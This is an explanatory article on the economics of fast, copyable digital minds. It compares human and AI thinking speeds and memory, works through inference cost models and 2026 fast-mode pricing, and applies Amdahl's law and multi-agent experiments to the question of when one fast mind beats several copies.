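# Economic and strategic effects of speed and memory advantages in digital minds

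## What does it mean for a digital mind to be fast or to have unlimited memory?

A digital mind is software that is a mind or does the work of one. Because it is software, it could in principle think many times faster than a person, keep everything it learns, and exist in as many copies as there are computers to hold it. The economist Robin Hanson was writing about the consequences of copyable minds by 1994, when software did little that people would call thinking. The main questions have changed little since then. They are what these capacities cost, what they are worth to the hardware's owners, who keeps the gain, and how they affect the wages, bargaining power and security of people who still think at human speed.

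The term "digital mind" covers both brain emulations and AI systems. A brain emulation, or em, is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as the original would. An AI system is software that does mental work without being a copy of anyone. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, made much the same distinction and added that AI designers can use any method that works, whereas an emulation has to reproduce what the brain does.

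Nobody can build an emulation today. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky attributes this to the limits of neuroscience, since researchers cannot yet observe a brain closely enough to know what the software should imitate. He guesses that running the finished program would be easier. He argues that an emulation could do most remote work if it had a simple virtual office with a screen and a keyboard. AI systems are already on sale, and anyone can measure their speed. Much of the theory about fast minds concerns emulations, but the measurements all come from AI systems, so a conclusion about one may not hold for the other.

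### Speed, volume and ability

Serial speed is how fast a single mind completes successive steps of thought. Throughput is the total amount of thinking that all copies do in an hour. A thousand emulations running at human speed have a thousand times one person's throughput but the same serial speed. If an argument needs forty steps and each depends on the one before, a thousand emulations will finish it hardly sooner than one would.

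Sotala points out that an organisation can add parallel thinking by adding people, but it cannot add serial speed that way. A mind with twice the serial power of a human brain might experience two seconds for every second on the clock. Even a mind that runs only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking time each year.

Speed and memory are distinct from intelligence. A mediocre lawyer running at 50 times human speed would finish a day's drafting in about ten minutes, but the contract would be as mediocre as before. If the lawyer spent the rest of the morning checking the draft, though, some of the extra speed would turn into quality. Extra parallel processing power may also improve quality. Sotala suggests that it could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind weigh more considerations at once when it makes a decision.

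### How fast people think

Comparisons usually start with the firing rate of neurons. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the peak rate at about 200 firings a second, compared with about two billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, which is a ratio of ten million. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 2 times a second. Using this average instead of the peak makes the ratio at least a hundred times larger. Popular figures for firing rates are higher partly because recordings pick up the busy neurons and miss the roughly 90% that are nearly silent. The time a neuron needs to recover limits it to around 250 to 1,000 firings a second.

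A processor may need a great many cycles to reproduce what a neuron does in a single firing, so the ratio of their speeds is a poor guide to how much faster a digital mind would think than a person. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reason from the same hardware comparison that humanlike digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. Their argument is about what electronics might permit, and no brain emulation exists on which to test it.

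How much people get done is a better baseline for economic purposes. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of human performance from most of a century and estimated a rate of about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For example, an advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second if a word has five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Professional StarCraft players also reach 10, people memorising binary digits about 5, a champion memorising a shuffled deck of cards about 18, and readers 28 to 45.

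*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can eliminate each second, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection to this measure from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They hold that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of the information a person handles. The objection matters for comparing people with robots, but much less for contracts, code or research, where employers pay for deliberate thought.

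People also follow only one line of deliberate thought at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves in sequence. A comfortable narration speed is about 160 words per minute, and Xie and Alanwar cite a figure of 238 words per minute for reading non-fiction.

### How fast AI systems produce text

AI language models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The testing firm Artificial Analysis timed one leading model of September 2026 at 62 tokens per second (*Claude Fable 5.1*). That is about 2,800 words a minute, 17 times as fast as a narrator speaks and 12 times as fast as a person reads. Models can run much faster on specialized chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service, in limited preview, that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, or nearly 34,000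 words a minute. The open model Kimi K2.6 reached 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026).

These figures are poor measures of how much faster a model thinks, because leading models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and the user can choose how long. According to Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* page, Claude Fable 5.2 at its lowest effort setting begins its answer after about 7 seconds, takes 5.5 minutes over an average test task and scores 54 on the firm's index of ability. At the highest setting, it begins after about 4 minutes, takes 41.8 minutes and scores 65. A token rate alone would not show that the same model took nearly eight times as long at the highest setting.

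Speed figures also depend on how the rate is defined. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines output speed as tokens divided by total request time, including the wait for the first token. Starting the clock at the first token would give a higher number. The human figures used for comparison measure speaking or reading, not thinking. Applying the typist's arithmetic to a model writing 2,800 words a minute would give about 230 bits per second, but the human measure counts only what changes the outcome, and some of a model's written reasoning changes nothing. Comparing the time taken to finish a task at equal quality is fairer, and the result will vary by type of task.

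### Subjective time

Subjective time is time measured by a mind's own steps of thought. For an emulation, it equals clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor. At 50x, an eight-hour day holds 400 subjective hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks.

| On the clock | At 10x | At 50x | At 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-second pause | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Ten minutes' wait for a reply | 1 hour 40 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | about a week |
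| An eight-hour working day | 2 working weeks | 10 working weeks | 200 working weeks |
| A calendar year | 10 years | 50 years | 1,000 years |

A faster mind gets more done between two events in the outside world, but it also experiences a longer wait for each of them. If an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed asks a human colleague a question and gets the answer ten minutes later, it has waited nearly seven subjective days. If the colleague spoke at 160 words a minute, the emulation would hear one word roughly every six subjective minutes. It would presumably do something else in the meantime or slow itself down.

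Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is also the correct measure of how much life a digital mind gains from living longer, provided it has experiences at all. The economic use of subjective time doesn't depend on whether the mind has experiences. For an AI system, "400 subjective hours" can simply mean as much work as a person would do in 400 hours. The system will be much faster than a person at drafting text, but may be little or no faster at work that has to wait on a laboratory.

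A speed-up factor also can't be interpreted without its baseline. OpenAI advertises its service as up to 14 times faster than its own standard processing. Standard processing already produces text much faster than any typist, so 14 times that speed is much faster than 14 times a typist's speed.

### Three kinds of memory

The term "unlimited memory" conflates three capacities that behave differently: the information a mind can consider at once, the records it can look up, and the skills it has learned.

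People can hold only a few pieces of information in working memory at once. Bostrom puts the limit at four or five chunks, and Xie and Alanwar cite an older estimate of about seven. The nearest equivalent in an AI model is the context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Most of the leading models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* have windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read. The largest window listed is ten million tokens.

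Dividing a model's million tokens of context by the five chunks a person can hold in working memory doesn't show how much more the model can hold, because one chunk can contain a lot of information. A chess master, for example, sees one familiar pattern where a novice sees several separate pieces. Bostrom also warns against comparing working memory directly with computer memory. Still, models can now find things in very long texts with some reliability. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving planted items from texts of between half a million and a million tokens. The test didn't measure reasoning over the whole text, which is harder than finding a passage.

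Stored records are the files, notes and databases that a mind can consult. They come closest to being unlimited, because a human life contains so little data compared with what a disk drive can hold. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in information at a memory champion's pace, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. The main limit is access, since a record helps only if the mind thinks to look for it, finds it, and has room for it in working memory.

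Learned skill, such as a surgeon's ability to operate, is stored in the strengths of connections between neurons in a brain or its emulation, and in the numerical weights that training sets in an AI model. Having access to a surgery textbook does not provide this skill. The brain seems to have more than enough capacity for what it learns. Zheng and Meister estimate that its connections could store at most 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times their figure for what a person takes in over a lifetime, though they call this bound a vast overestimate. Storage is therefore unlikely to be the first limit reached by an emulation that lives through 50 subjective years in each calendar year. The number of connections cannot show whether a humanlike mind would stay flexible and sane over several centuries.

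Copying a whole digital mind copies its records, context and skills, but some of these are easier to transfer separately than others. Records are the easiest, since any mind that can read the format can use them. Text in an AI model's context window is almost as easy to transfer, because a different model can read it afresh. Moving a single skill from one mind to another is far less certain to work, and Sotala expects it to work only to the extent that skills come in separable modules. Bostrom adds that exchanging memories directly requires a standard format, which the first brain emulations would not have. Such an emulation could not transfer only its knowledge of tax law directly to a colleague, so someone would have to copy the whole emulation, including its childhood memories.

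### What copying adds

Sotala's survey and Bostrom's chapter are the two standard lists of digital advantages. The list on the AI Impacts site is Bostrom's own text, so it does not count as independent support. Besides speed and memory, both lists include the ability to edit a mind and cooperation without conflict between copies, and Sotala's also includes freedom from human biases. The two lists agree closely on speed. Sotala names serial and parallel processing power, while Bostrom names the speed of the components, their number, and the speed of signals between them. Bostrom compares signals along a nerve fibre, which travel at most 120 metres a second, with signals between processors, which travel at the speed of light. On memory, Bostrom lists greater storage capacity and the sharing of memories between copies, and Sotala lists the transfer of skills.

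Copying makes a digital mind's other advantages more valuable. Sotala observes that a human worker takes two or three decades to become productive, and the next worker has to start from nothing. A digital mind needs to be educated only once, after which another equally experienced worker costs only as much as the hardware.

A digital mind could have some of these advantages without the others. Sotala concludes that gains in speed depend on hardware continuing to improve, copying depends on having enough hardware, and nearly everything else depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. Minds that nobody understands or knows how to edit, as early emulations would probably be, could therefore still be fast and numerous.

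Suppose such an emulation, running at 50x, spends one calendar day on a client's files, which gives it ten working weeks with them. By the next morning its owner could have a hundred minds that know the files equally well, given a hundred times the hardware. From then on, each copy learns different things. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Emulations without a shared format for memories would have to tell each other in words what they had learned, as colleagues do now, though fifty times faster.

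## What does extra speed cost?

For brain emulations, the usual starting point is a cost curve that Hanson sketched on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Over most of the curve, a faster emulation costs no more per thought. A brain consists of billions of slow cells working side by side, so one fast circuit could imitate many of them in turn. To double an emulation's speed, its owner would install twice as many circuits and give each one half as many cells. Hardware, energy and cooling would cost about twice as much per hour, but the emulation would do twice as much thinking.

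Hanson guesses that an emulation's hourly cost stays proportional to its speed up to perhaps a million times human speed. Above that, a 1% gain in speed adds more than 1% to the hourly cost, and the premium grows without limit as the emulation nears the fastest feasible speed, perhaps a billion times human. Very slow emulations also cost more per thought, because the owner has to store a whole mind however little it thinks.

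Suppose thinking costs $1 per subjective hour and storage costs one cent per hour of real time. A project of 400 subjective hours costs about $400 whether the emulation runs at human speed or finishes in 24 minutes at 1,000 times human speed. At a thousandth of human speed, each subjective hour takes 1,000 hours of real time, so storage adds $10 to the $1 cost of thinking.

An emulation could also change speed temporarily. Hanson expects short bursts to be cheap if the hardware can absorb the extra heat, but longer changes might require moving the emulation to other hardware, with a switching cost each time. His cost curve does not include a starting price, and one reader commented on the post that the computer could cost significantly more than a human body for a long period. The figures of a million and a billion are also rough guesses.

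### Why AI models leave the proportional range

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the cost of speed for several well-known AI models from the properties of real chips. It assumes that a provider rents Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour each.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each. Once it has fetched a weight, it can use it for many customers' requests at the same time. The number of requests it handles together is the batch size. On a single chip, with short texts, Erdil's formula is:

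time per token = the larger of M ÷ B and 2 × N × b ÷ C

Here M is the size of the weights in bytes, B is how many bytes the chip reads per second, N is the number of weights, b is the batch size, and C is how many operations the chip does per second. The first quantity is reading time and the second is arithmetic time.

Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has eight billion weights of two bytes each. To generate each token, an H100 chip takes 4.8 milliseconds to read all the weights but only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one request, so it can serve about 300 requests in the time it takes to read the weights once. A customer using the chip alone would pay about $2.70 in rent per million tokens. If 300 customers shared it, each would pay less than a cent. Each customer would get about 200 tokens per second either way, so serving fewer customers at once on one chip costs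 each of them more without making their text arrive sooner.

To go faster, the provider has to split the weights across several chips, so that each chip reads only its share. If the chips could combine their results instantly, eight chips would give eight times the speed at the same cost per token, exactly as in Hanson's proportional range. In practice they have to exchange partial results about four times in each layer of the model, and the next calculation can't start until the exchange is over. Llama 3 70B, a larger model in the same family, has 80 layers and so needs 320 exchanges for every token. Each exchange also takes longer when more chips take part. At the best batch size, the formula becomes:

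time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√G − 1) + M ÷ (G × B)

L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, h the delay for one hop between chips (about a microsecond) and G the number of chips. The first term is communication time, which grows as the provider adds chips. The second is reading time, which shrinks. For Llama 3 70B with two-byte weights, the formula gives roughly these results:

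| Chips | Reading (milliseconds) | Communication (milliseconds) | Tokens per second | Cost per token (1 = no delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 160 | 15 |

Going from four chips to eight is still good value. At 26 chips, one more would add as much communication time as it saved in reading time, so the model can't run any faster on this hardware. A provider that used 100 chips would pay far more than one that used 26 and get a slower service. Erdil finds the number of chips that maximizes speed by setting the slope of the formula to zero, which gives (M ÷ (B × L × r × h)) to the power of two thirds.

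In this simple version, a token generated at top speed costs only about three times the lowest possible cost. Erdil calls that result unrealistic because the formula includes the delay of each exchange but not the limit on how much data the connections can carry. Larger batches involve more data, so a provider that wants fast exchanges has to serve fewer customers at once, which leaves fewer customers to share the cost of each reading.

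Erdil's full model includes this limit and the time it takes to start each operation, and it assumes that providers use a shortcut called speculative decoding. With these assumptions, Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights offers the best value at 107 tokens per second, with seven chips serving 136 requests together at $0.27 per million tokens. Its top speed is 189 tokens per second, with 24 chips serving a single request. At the same rent per chip, that costs about $70 per million tokens, or about 260 times as much for less than twice the speed. A provider could get most of the extra speed for much less by letting a few more customers share the chips, but the cost still rises steeply near the top speed. The other language models' top speeds were also around twice their best-value speeds. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, went from 116 to 215 tokens per second, and Llama 3.1 405B went from 61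 to 122.

"Best value" here depends on how much customers care about speed. Erdil assumes that a token's value rises as a power of its delivery speed, and finds that a power of about 3 fits the services on sale in 2024 (the caption to the results above gives 4). With a power of 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much. Erdil inferred the power from what providers chose to sell and did not ask customers what they would pay.

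As a rule of thumb, Erdil finds that a model's top speed falls with the square root of its number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion weights and 56 for one with 405 billion, which roughly matched the fastest services on Nvidia chips. Long texts also raise the cost, because the model has to reread its stored notes on all the earlier text for each new token, and customers can't share those notes. With 100,000 tokens of text in view, Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 gigabytes of notes per token. At $2 an hour for a chip, that reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens.

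### Cheaper ways to go faster

Better software can add speed at little extra cost. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the predictions up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one, then the process repeats. The acceptance rule gives the output the same statistical distribution as if the large model had generated every token. Erdil calculates that if the large model accepts 80% of the predictions, Llama 3.1 405B speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54 to $7.33.

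Making memory faster speeds up token generation by a much smaller factor. Chips from the company Groq read memory up to 24 times as fast as an Nvidia H100, but the fastest Groq services were generally only two or three times as fast as the fastest on Nvidia chips. This roughly matches the simple formula, in which the shortest possible time per token is inversely proportional to the cube root of reading speed. The cube root of 24 is about 2.9. Erdil estimates that speed at a fixed cost per token rose by around 25% per generation over three generations of Nvidia chips.

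Cerebras tries to avoid the communication problem by putting computing power and memory on a single processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, so data travels a shorter distance. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI and Cerebras agreed in January 2026 to install 750 megawatts of this low-latency capacity in stages until 2028. OpenAI's Ultrafast service reaches 750 tokens per second on these chips, five times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, according to the Cerebras post *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026).

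General-purpose chips can also reach such speeds. Harris's (2026) article for Nvidia, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes how OpenAI runs a later model, GPT-6 Astra, at up to eight times its standard speed on Nvidia's general-purpose Blackwell chips. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on these chips. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석* measured the standard service at 71 tokens per second, so eight times that would be nearly 570. Every top speed in Erdil's full model is below 220 tokens per second. Erdil's numbers are for the H100 and its standard communication software. Better hardware and software have since raised the limit, though communication delay still imposes one.

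Similar delays might keep emulations well below Hanson's figure of a million times human speed. Suppose an emulation ran on many chips that had to exchange signals once per subjective millisecond, about the shortest time in which a neuron can recover between firings. If each exchange took ten microseconds, the emulation could not exceed 100 times human speed. At a million times human speed, each exchange would have to finish within a nanosecond, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. The actual limit would depend on how engineers divided the brain among the chips, since distant regions may not need to exchange signals so often. But keeping cost proportional to speed up to a million times human speed seems to require a very compact machine as well as fast circuits.

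### What providers charge

Anthropic began selling a faster version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gives the price as $150 per million output tokens for up to 2.5 times the speed, compared with $25 at standard speed. By the end of May, fast mode cost twice the standard price, down from six times. Apidog's *Claude Opus 4.8 Pricing* (2026) lists the later Opus 4.8 at $25 standard and $50 fast, again for 2.5 times the speed. In December, Anthropic's *Pricing* still listed fast mode at twice the standard rate for the newer Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

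Under OpenAI's November 2026 price list, customers pay more for faster output and less if they can wait. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 at standard speed. Customers pay 30% less if they can wait up to two hours for a background request, 40% less if they can wait eight hours, and half the standard rate, or $20, for batch processing. Fast mode costs $80. Ultrafast costs $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 from March 1, which is twelve times the batch price for the same model.

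The discounts for waiting don't conflict with Hanson's premium for very slow minds, because a model need not run slowly to handle a delayed request. The provider can start the request when there is room in a batch or when chips would otherwise be idle.

The price per token also leaves out much of what speed costs. A model running at 2.5 times its standard speed writes 2.5 times as many tokens in an hour, so at twice the price per token it costs five times as much per hour. The table shows this for models whose price and speed are both public. Each speed is the provider's stated maximum, as a multiple of the model's standard speed.

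| Service | Speed (up to) | Price per token | Cost per hour (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, February 2026 | 2.5x | 6x | 15x |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 fast | 2.5x | 2x | 5x |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Fast | 2.5x | 2x | 5x |
| GPT-6 Astra Fast | 2x | 2x | 4x |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 8x | 6x | 48x |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, to February 2027 | 4.5x | 3x | 13.5x |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 4.5x | 6x | 27x |

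DataNorth's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* gives the 2x figure for GPT-6 Astra Fast. The-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* gives the 4.5x figure and attributes it to OpenAI. The best-known multiple, OpenAI's 14x, applies only to GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. OpenAI announced that service without a price, so combining 14x with the later price of six times standard would make speed look cheaper than it is.

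GPT-6 Astra writing continuously at 71 tokens per second produces about 256,000 tokens an hour, which cost $13 at the standard rate. Ultrafast would produce the same number of tokens in seven and a half minutes for $77, so a customer would pay $64 more to save 52 minutes. Running Ultrafast at full speed for a whole hour would cost about $610. A model that spends part of the hour waiting for other software would cost less per hour, but its user would also gain less from the extra speed.

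### How much speed the customer gets

The advertised multiples are maximums. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens per second on live traffic, only 18% above the 71 that Artificial Analysis measured for the standard service. The two firms used different methods, so the true gain could be larger, but the comparison doesn't support a typical gain of 2x. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises large business customers more than 80 tokens per second from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times the standard speed, then the standard speed is about 54 tokens per second, and the promised minimum is about 1.5 times that speed rather than 2.5 times.

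Fast modes also shorten only part of the wait. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says that the model and its abilities stay the same, and that it mainly writes faster rather than starting sooner. If a request takes 10 seconds to start and 100 seconds to write, writing 2.5 times as fast cuts the total from 110 seconds to 50, which makes the whole request 2.2 times as fast.

Customers can't always buy as much speed as they want. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, some requests may run at standard speed and standard price if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Anthropic sets a separate limit on fast requests and rejects those above it. Ultrafast is open only to organisations that OpenAI has given access, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*.

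### Prices are not costs

These prices show what buyers pay for speed, but they are weak evidence of what speed costs to produce. OpenAI decided months in advance to double the Ultrafast price in March 2027, and the cost of running the chips will not suddenly double then. Anthropic's developer documentation listed fast Opus 4.7 at $150 alongside fast Opus 4.8 at $50, although both models cost $25 at standard speed and offered the same speed-up. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run the newer model, or it may have just decided to charge less.

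Prices do not always follow costs closely. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, software improvements had cut the company's serving costs by 20%. OpenAI then lowered the price of one model by 80% and another by 20%, and left the standard price of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. Longer texts make each token more expensive to produce in Erdil's model, yet Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000 on most of its recent models.

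Competition probably keeps prices closer to costs for open models, because any company with enough chips can sell access to them. In an early comparison, Erdil found that providers of two Llama models charged less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. OpenAI alone sets the price of a fast GPT-6.2 Astra, and it has not published what the service costs to run.

Buyers have to weigh the price of speed against the price of more copies. A company could run five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 at standard speed for the hourly cost of one at 2.5x, and together the five would write twice as much. It could run 48 standard copies of GPT-6 Astra for the price of one on Ultrafast, with six times the total output. In the range where Hanson has cost proportional to speed, an owner would pay the same for one emulation at 50x as for fifty at human speed, so even a small advantage from having a single fast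 mind would be reason enough to choose it. With AI models at current prices, the advantage has to be large enough to justify giving up half or more of the output.

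## When is one faster mind worth more than several ordinary ones?

One fast mind beats a team of ordinary ones when each step of the work depends on the step before it. For example, when an engineer traces a fault in a machine, the result of one test determines which test to run next. But a thousand clerks could each check one of a thousand invoices at the same time, because none would need to know what the others had found.

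Most projects combine work that must be done in order, work that a team can share, and time spent waiting. Suppose a project would take one mind at human speed 100 hours. The mind spends 20 of those hours waiting for something external, such as a delivery, a laboratory result or a signature. Another 32 hours are thinking that has to happen in order, and the remaining 48 are thinking that several minds could share.

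Ten copies would cut the 48 hours to 4.8 but leave the rest unchanged, and finish in 20 + 32 + 4.8 = 56.8 hours. One mind running at 10x speed would cut all 80 hours of thinking to 8 and finish in 28 hours. No mind could finish in less than 20 hours, however fast it ran.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors can speed up a job only as far as the part they can't share allows. The usual formula for Amdahl's law applies to any improvement that affects only part of a job:

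speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

In this formula, p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. Ten copies make 48% of the project ten times as fast, so the whole project becomes 1.76 times as fast. A mind running at 10x speeds up 80% of the project by the same factor, so the whole project becomes 3.57 times as fast. As k grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 1.92 for the copies and 5 for the faster mind.

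| Who does the work | Hours to finish |
|---|---|
| One mind at human speed | 100 |
| Two copies | 76 |
| Ten copies | 56.8 |
| Unlimited copies | 52 |
| One mind at 2x | 60 |
| One mind at 2.5x | 52 |
| One mind at 10x | 28 |
| One mind at 50x | 21.6 |
| One mind at 1,000x | 20.1 |
| Ten copies, each at 10x | 23.7 |

A single mind running at 2.5x, the top speed Anthropic advertises for its fast mode, would finish this project as soon as any number of ordinary copies could. But the gains from speed shrink quickly. Going from human speed to 2x saves 40 hours, while going from 50x to 1,000x saves about an hour and a half.

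These results depend on the mix of work. If a team could divide all 80 hours of thinking, ten copies would also finish in 28 hours, and a hundred copies would finish in 20.8. Ten copies can match a mind running at 10x speed but never beat it by dividing the work, because the fast mind can do the same tasks one after another in the same time. The copies are the better choice only if they have some other advantage, such as a lower price or different skills.

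The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same problem sooner. Likewise, an owner with ten ordinary-speed copies could run ten 100-hour projects at once and finish them all after 100 hours. If each project takes 80 hours of thinking followed by 20 hours of waiting, one mind at 10x speed could do the thinking for a project in 8 hours and start the next while the last one waits. It would finish its first project after 28 hours and its tenth after 100, so the average project would be done after 64 hours instead of 100. For an owner with many separate projects, speed is therefore worth paying for only if somebody can use the earlier results.

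### When the premium is worth paying

An owner should pay for speed when the value of finishing earlier exceeds the premium. If the fast and standard services use the same number of tokens, the condition is:

v × t > (m − 1) × C

Each hour of earlier completion is worth v, the number of hours saved is t, the price multiple is m, and the token bill at standard speed is C.

Suppose the 100-hour project has a standard token bill of $200, and a fast service offers 4.5 times the speed at three times the price. The bill rises by $400, to $600. The 80 hours of thinking shrink to 17.8, so the project finishes in 37.8 hours, 62.2 hours sooner. The fast service is worth buying if each hour saved is worth more than about $6.40.

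That calculation overstates the value of the fast service, because the owner could also have used ten copies at standard speed. If the copies needed no extra tokens to coordinate, they would finish in 56.8 hours for the original $200. Compared with them, the fast mind saves only 19 hours for its $400, or about $21 per hour saved.

The value of saving an hour varies much more than the price of speed. If a factory has stopped until someone finds the fault, saving an hour may be worth thousands of dollars. If someone starts a project in the evening and reads the result at nine the next morning, finishing at three instead of seven is worth nothing. Speed is also worthless on a task that runs alongside a longer one, since the project can't finish until the longer task does.

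Customers who pay by the token pay nothing while a model waits. An emulation's owner might have to rent hardware by the hour, even when the emulation is idle. If hardware for one mind at human speed rents for $1 an hour, and rent rises in proportion to speed, the 80 hours of thinking cost $80 however the owner arranges them. But an owner who has to keep the hardware for the whole project pays $100 for one mind at human speed, $280 for one at 10x and $568 for ten copies. The ten copies cost most because nine of them are idle for 52 hours. The fast mind is idle only for the 20 hours of waiting, but each of those hours costs $10, compared with $1 for each copy, so its owner has a strong reason to find it other work during that time.

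### How much thinking has to happen in order?

The example assumed that the 32 hours of thinking were sequential. Computer scientists have a theory of which problems must be solved in sequence, and Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, requires more sequential steps and not just more parallel computing.

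Sudoku illustrates when one faster mind is worth more than several ordinary ones. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many of the blanks independently, so several players could work on it at once. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so the player has to follow a long chain of deductions. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

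Formally, a problem is parallel if a network of simple logic gates can solve it with a reasonable number of gates and a longest chain of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million items, the square of the logarithm (to base 2) is about 400 steps. A problem is inherently serial if no such network exists. The chain might then need a million steps for the same input, and shortening it could require an impossibly large number of extra gates.

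One example is a pattern called Rule 110, in which eight simple rules determine each row of black and white cells from the row above. As far as anyone knows, finding a cell in the thousandth row generally requires working through the rows before it. Liu and colleagues argue that the same is true of predicting how colliding particles move, of many decisions made in sequence, and of mathematical questions in which each calculation uses the result of an earlier one.

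The theory also explains why token speed matters so much for language models. A standard model does a fixed number of sequential steps per token, however hard the question is. It can carry out a longer chain of steps by writing out its reasoning token by token. Running more copies of the model adds more chains but doesn't make any of them longer.

Liu and colleagues cite experiments that fit this account. Aggarwal and Welleck compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote over several short attempts, using the same total number of tokens. The long chain did consistently better on four sets of mathematics problems. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting stopped helping, while longer reasoning kept improving the score until the context window was full. However, voting is a crude way to use copies, because the copies don't divide up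 the question or check each other's work.

The hypothesis rests on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time have no fast parallel solution, and it does not prove that any particular job is sequential. The results also describe the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method might handle most of the cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. A proof that a task needs many steps also does not show how much a customer would pay to finish them faster, since a million steps take a microprocessor less than a thousandth of a second, while a million tokens take a language model several hours.

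### What happens when AI agents share a task

Experiments on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, give more direct evidence about dividing work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, team structure and type of task. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

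The experiment compared four team structures. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A centralized team had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralized team, every agent could talk to every other, and a hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct conversation. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions. The researchers also matched the total rounds of work, so each member of a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The experiment therefore tested whether to divide a fixed amount of thinking among several agents, which is the choice an owner with a fixed budget faces.

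| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Weakest team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Across all the tasks and structures, the average effect of using a team was almost zero (−0.3%), but there was a very large gain in finance and a very large loss in planning.

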